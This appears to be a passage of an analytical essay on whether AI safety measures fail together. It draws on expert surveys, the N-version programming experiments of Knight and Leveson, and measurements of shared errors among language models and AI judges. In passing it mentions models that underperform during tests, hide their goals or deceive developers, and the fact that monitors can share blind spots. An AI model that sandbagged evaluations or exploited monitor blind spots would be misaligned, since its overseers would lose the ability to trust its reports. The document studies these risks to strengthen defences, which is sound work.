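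Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how often the catastrophes would coincide. Under Business as Usual, 18 risks had a probability of at least 10%. If these risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the same events caused all of them, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. Some overlap is certain, because an AI-assisted biological attack could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

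### Surveys that rate each measure separately

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025, rating about ten areas each. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew, then gave each area two scores from 1 to 5 according to how strongly they agreed with two statements:

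- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25. The next table lists the five leading areas, followed by three techniques that also appear in Dung and Mai's table.

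| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Importance ratings |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
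| Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 | 9 |
| RLAIF | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |

A change in one person's rating could alter the order at the top. If one of the three people who gave forecasting a 5 for importance had given it a 3, forecasting would have dropped from first place to sixth. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to be included, among them every area in fairness, privacy and ethics.

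O'Brien and colleagues did not ask for scores under different scenarios, and they report no correlation or cluster analysis. They group the results by theme and note that nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring. A funder who followed the ranking alone could therefore end up with many measures that share a weakness. Tests for weapons knowledge, cyber abilities and deception may all give false reassurance if models learn to underperform during tests. The survey lists the detection of hidden abilities as a separate area, ranked sixth.

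The importance question also assumes that a measure works, as do the links between agendas and problems in the *Shallow Review*. An expert could give debate a 5 because a working version would be valuable, while expecting it to fail. We therefore can't convert these scores into failure probabilities.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Experts disagreed most about the design of AI systems whose safety people can verify, which includes Dalrymple's work on guaranteed-safe AI. They may have disagreed about whether such designs would work, or about whether we need them. Suppose two experts agree that a measure has a 90% chance of working if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. If one thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard and the other thinks 80%, their overall ratings will be 26% and 74%. They would seem to disagree about the measure if they answered only a single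 question, although they agree on every cell of the matrix.

The think tank Rethink Priorities ran a larger survey on governance, which it sent to 229 people in October and November 2022 and which received 107 responses (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*). Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a particular project. Open Philanthropy commissioned the work, and Rethink Priorities shares the summary of results on request, under a policy on passing it on.

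As MichaelA and MaxRa describe it, the funding question concerns each goal in general, not its value in a particular scenario. But they also asked respondents for their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. An analyst could group the ratings by theory and treat each theory as a column. This would be better than having no columns, but people who prefer one theory may also rate more generously or have more faith in governments in every scenario.

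Differences in how generously experts rate are a particular concern when they support nearly every measure. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found that 51 experts overwhelmingly supported many AI safety practices, including outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. With so much agreement, much of the remaining variation could come from how readily each expert agrees with statements.

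### When optimism looks like correlation

Even a survey that asks about scenarios can give the wrong correlation if the analyst pools the answers carelessly. In this invented example, two raters score measures A and B out of 10.

| Rater | A in scenario 1 | A in scenario 2 | B in scenario 1 | B in scenario 2 |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Rater 1 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Both raters think measure A works better in scenario 1 and measure B works better in scenario 2, so the correlation between A and B is −1 for each rater. Pooling all the answers gives a correlation of +0.8, but only because rater 1 gives both measures high scores and rater 2 gives both low scores.

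The raters' averages are 8 and 2, and the gap between them contributes +9 to the covariance. The scenarios contribute −1, for a total of +8. Each measure has a variance of 10, with 9 from the raters and 1 from the scenarios, so the correlation is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. The difference between the raters hides the negative covariance across scenarios, which is the pattern the funder wants to see.

Subtracting each rater's mean before comparing the measures corrects this. With 8 subtracted from rater 1's scores and 2 from rater 2's, both raters have +1 and −1 for A and −1 and +1 for B, which gives the correct pooled correlation of −1.

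This correction can itself create a false correlation if there is only one score per measure. With two measures, one score is then as far above the rater's mean as the other is below it, so the correlation is always −1. With k measures whose scores have equal variances, the average correlation is −1/(k − 1), which would be about −0.02 for the 53 goals in the Rethink Priorities survey but −0.11 for someone who rated ten research areas.

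The raters also need to score the same things. In both the MIT survey and O'Brien and colleagues' survey, respondents chose to rate subjects they knew. If a respondent rated only areas they admired, subtracting their mean score would remove a real difference between those areas and the rest. A similar problem affects comparisons between risks in the MIT survey. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th when people with relevant expertise rated severity, but eighth when the whole panel chose its top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar risks may have seemed more salient, or that the severity scale missed something.

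Some raters also favour a whole family of measures, such as everything that uses human feedback. Subtracting one overall mean leaves that preference in the data. To isolate the effect of the scenarios, an analyst should subtract each rater's mean for each measure.

However, if the differences between raters reflect real disagreement about the world, they should stay in the calculation of joint failure. Suppose the scores above are probabilities of success, so that 9 means 90%. The probability that A and B both fail is then 0.03 according to rater 1 and 0.63 according to rater 2. A funder who considers the two raters equally likely to be right should treat each rater being right as a further scenario and average the two probabilities, which gives 0.33. Averaging the raters' scores in each cell first would give only 0.24, because it would discard the possibility that rater 2 is right about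 both measures.

### A survey that would fill the matrix

To fill the matrix, each expert should score every measure under every scenario and separately estimate how likely each scenario is. The scores should be probabilities, not levels of agreement. For example, one question could be, "If alignment is hard and companies adopt this measure, how likely is it to fail to prevent a catastrophe?" The survey would also have to specify the budget and what counts as adoption, so that experts don't imagine different versions of the measure.

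Experts could assign the scenario probabilities by dividing 100 points, as in the MIT survey. The scenarios must not overlap, and the list should include "none of these", since the points given to that option would show how much probability the matrix leaves out. Experts would need a reminder to score the measures as if each scenario were true, even if they think it very unlikely.

The number of questions each expert can answer limits the size of the table. Under four scenarios, scoring all 105 of O'Brien and colleagues' areas would take 420 answers per person, while scoring ten measures would take a more reasonable 40. If that is still too many, the organisers could give each expert five of the ten measures at random, to be rated under all four scenarios. Each pair of measures would then go to about two ninths of the experts, or around 60 people in a panel as large as MIT's but only 12 in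 one the size of O'Brien's. Random allocation would prevent people from rating only their favourites, although some would have to judge measures outside their speciality.

The analyst should calculate joint failure from each expert's ratings separately before averaging, and report the spread across experts. If the organisers use the Delphi method, they should also keep the first-round answers, because experts who have read one another's reasons may start to make the same mistakes.

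These scores would not show whether two measures tend to fail together within a scenario. For a few important pairs, the survey could ask, "If alignment is hard and A has already failed, how likely is B to fail?" The analyst could compare the answer with the expert's original figure for B.

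## Measured joint failures in redundant software and in language models

Experts asked how often two safety measures would fail together have little experience to draw on. Software engineers have more, because they can write several programs for the same task, run them on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. Researchers have since counted the mistakes that language models share in a similar way.

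### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, a vote among fairly unreliable programs can be very reliable. Some advocates therefore hoped to save money on testing, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

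Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a threat. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

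In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million further random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed a test if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the reference. Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed.

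| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
| - | - |
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, there would have been only about 127 such inputs, a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

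Much of the excess came from particular pairs. Of the 162 pairs of one Virginia program and one Irvine program, only 36 ever failed on the same input. In one of those pairs, the Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and the Irvine program failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Their failure correlation is about 0.59.

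About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which goes wrong in borderline cases with limited-precision arithmetic. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one possible arrangement of the points. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

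Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, a roughly 17-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. However, Littlewood and colleagues note that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment's problem was too small, its testing inadequate and its programming process casual, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, programmers had written six versions in six languages, and the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

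Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting their result. They wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The 200 tests were an entry requirement for the study, in addition to the students' own testing. On diversity, the specification for the six-language experiment ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, whereas theirs stated only what the program had to do.

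Knight and Leveson's best argument was that the number of identical faults doesn't measure joint failure. In their experiment, seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, had caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA researchers had not published a test of whether failures were independent, so their results could not contradict Knight and Leveson's.

A NASA experiment then supported Knight and Leveson, because its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions using a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the research group. The critics' objection was still reasonable, since students writing a few hundred lines of code may not represent professionals building a flight-control system. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the program they studied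 and never claimed that N-version programming was useless.

### Inputs that are difficult for everyone

Why should people who never speak to each other make programs that fail together? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the idea that some inputs are harder to handle than others. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. If two teams work separately, each is in effect drawing a program at random from this population. On a given input x, both programs therefore fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs, according to how often each occurs, gives:

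P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

This is the covariance formula for two interventions with identical rows. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so separate teams produce independent failures only in that unlikely case. As with the two pumps in the emergency cooling system, one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard.

This can matter even when errors are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs, one in 100,000, cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails with probability 0.0002. If failures were independent, a vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varies across inputs, it takes 17 versions to get the failure rate that low.

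Adding versions can even do harm, because if more than half of all programs fail on some input, a larger vote is more likely to get that input wrong. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, at least half of all programs fail on some inputs, and the probability of failure stays above five in a million however many versions vote.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team draws from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller's 1989 extension, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drops this assumption. A manager can make teams use different programming languages or ways of testing, and each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. The covariance Cov(θA, θB) replaces the variance in the formula and, unlike a variance, can be negative.

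In practice, negative covariance is hard to find. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data. The correlation was negative in a second experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. But even a smaller positive covariance is useful, so they recommend using different methods when the methods are about equally good. If five versions are built using three methods and one working version is enough, a 2–2–1 split is better than 3–1–1.

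This advice doesn't always hold for a majority vote. Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs. Program A fails on inputs 1 and 2, B on 2 and 3, and C on 1 and 3. Each program fails 20% of the time, but the vote fails 30% of the time because two of the three programs fail on each of inputs 1, 2 and 3. If one correct program were enough, the system would never fail. Whether diversity helps can depend on how the parts combine, so a funder should find out whether a set of safety measures works more like a vote or a series of backups.

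### From inputs to scenarios

These models apply to AI safety if each input is a scenario, each program is an intervention, and an input's frequency is the scenario's weight. A development method is then a family of interventions, such as all those that train a model on human feedback, and its difficulty function is that family's row in the matrix.

Two companies may develop their own versions of RLHF without communicating, but both versions will struggle if human raters can't judge the outputs. Separate staff and code therefore aren't enough to justify treating the two as independent. The case for independence would be stronger if one company used a method that doesn't rely on human judgement, provided that method wasn't much less reliable.

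The analogy has limits, however. Knight and Leveson ran their programs on a million inputs, so they could estimate the probability of joint failure by counting, but humanity will face the arrival of very powerful AI only once. Knight and Leveson could also identify wrong outputs by checking them against a reference program, while a model that hides its goals may leave developers unsure whether a technique has failed.

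The programs also had no effect on which radar data arrived, whereas safety measures and hostile AI systems can change the conditions that the defences face. Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes an average pair of programs from a population, but a funder has a particular pair of measures, which may be much better or worse than average, like the Virginia and Irvine programs that shared 323 failures.

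### Wrong answers that language models share

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) observes that interest in N-version programming has returned because language models can write extra versions cheaply. But versions from different models may not differ much if the models make the same mistakes. The same problem arises when one model checks another's work.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used results from two public leaderboards, one from the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, from Stanford.

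| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than random guessing would predict. Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Accuracy mattered more than sharing a company on HELM. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models from different companies agree on about 60% of their shared errors if both have average accuracy, and on about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Buying a second model from another company may therefore provide less protection than it seems, especially if both models are among the best available.

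These percentages are not failure correlations, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If two models each err independently on 20% of questions, both err on 4%, and they could still choose the same wrong answer on all of those. The measure is useless for monitors that only answer "safe" or "unsafe", because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

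Random guessing is also a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models trained on different data might often agree on them. And if the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models that agree on the correct answer will be counted as sharing an error. Either effect could make strong models look more alike in their mistakes than they are.

Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring comes closer to counting joint failures. Each firm uses a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead uses a randomly chosen language model, about 20% get none. Not all of these rejections are mistakes, since a weak applicant should do badly with every firm. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is much less likely to get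 an interview through another model than if the firms ranked applicants independently.

### Models that judge and train other models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a different measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement one would expect from their accuracy:

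CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probabilities that each model assigns to all the options, not just its top choice.

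Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without showing the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, partly because similar models also tended to be more accurate. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

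In tests of weak-to-strong generalisation on 12 pairs of models, the stronger model gained more on tasks where it differed more from its supervisor. Goel and colleagues suggest that the two models have complementary knowledge on those tasks. Developers choosing a supervisor can therefore vary how similar it is to the stronger model, an option that a matrix with a single row for weak-to-strong generalisation does not show.

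Both papers find that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a failure correlation measured on one generation of models will be too low for the next. Both papers date from the first half of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, so repeating the measurements would be better than reusing the numbers.

### Safety benchmarks that follow general capability

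Benchmarks, like models, can be correlated. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that about half of the safety benchmarks it studied track general capability, meaning that models that are better at most tasks also tend to score higher on these benchmarks. A company could therefore improve its safety scores just by building a more capable model.

This is a correlation across models, whereas Knight and Leveson's was across inputs. It suggests that good scores on two such benchmarks are weaker evidence of safety than two separate successes, because general ability could explain both scores. It doesn't show whether two safety techniques would fail together, since both could improve the same benchmark but fail in quite different circumstances.

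### Putting measured failures into a matrix

Data like these could replace some of the guesses in a matrix, particularly where an intervention relies on AI systems to supervise others, as RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and monitoring do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers test two AI monitors on 1,000 records of known misbehaviour. Each monitor misses 100 of them, and 40 of the misses are the same. If the monitors failed independently, they would be expected to share 10 misses, so the failure correlation is about 0.33. In a column for present-day models in ordinary use, the analyst can then enter a joint failure probability of 0.04 instead of multiplying 0.1 by 0.1. The joint probability includes the dependence within a scenario that separate scores leave out.

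The records have to resemble what the monitors will face. Littlewood and colleagues warn that engineers cannot test a program in one environment and then predict how reliable it will be in another. Researchers therefore can't copy the 0.04 into a column for models that deceive their developers from early in training, or for a sudden jump in capabilities, because nobody has a sample of failures from those scenarios. Researchers can build models that imitate some of these conditions, but someone then has to judge how good the imitation is. They also can't derive the columns' weights from counts of shared errors.

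Rare failures are hard to measure even in familiar conditions. To be 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure, and for one in 10,000 they need about 46,000. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high. By the same arithmetic, confirming the one-in-ten-billion risk in Dung and Mai's example of ten independent layers would take about 46 billion tests without a joint failure.
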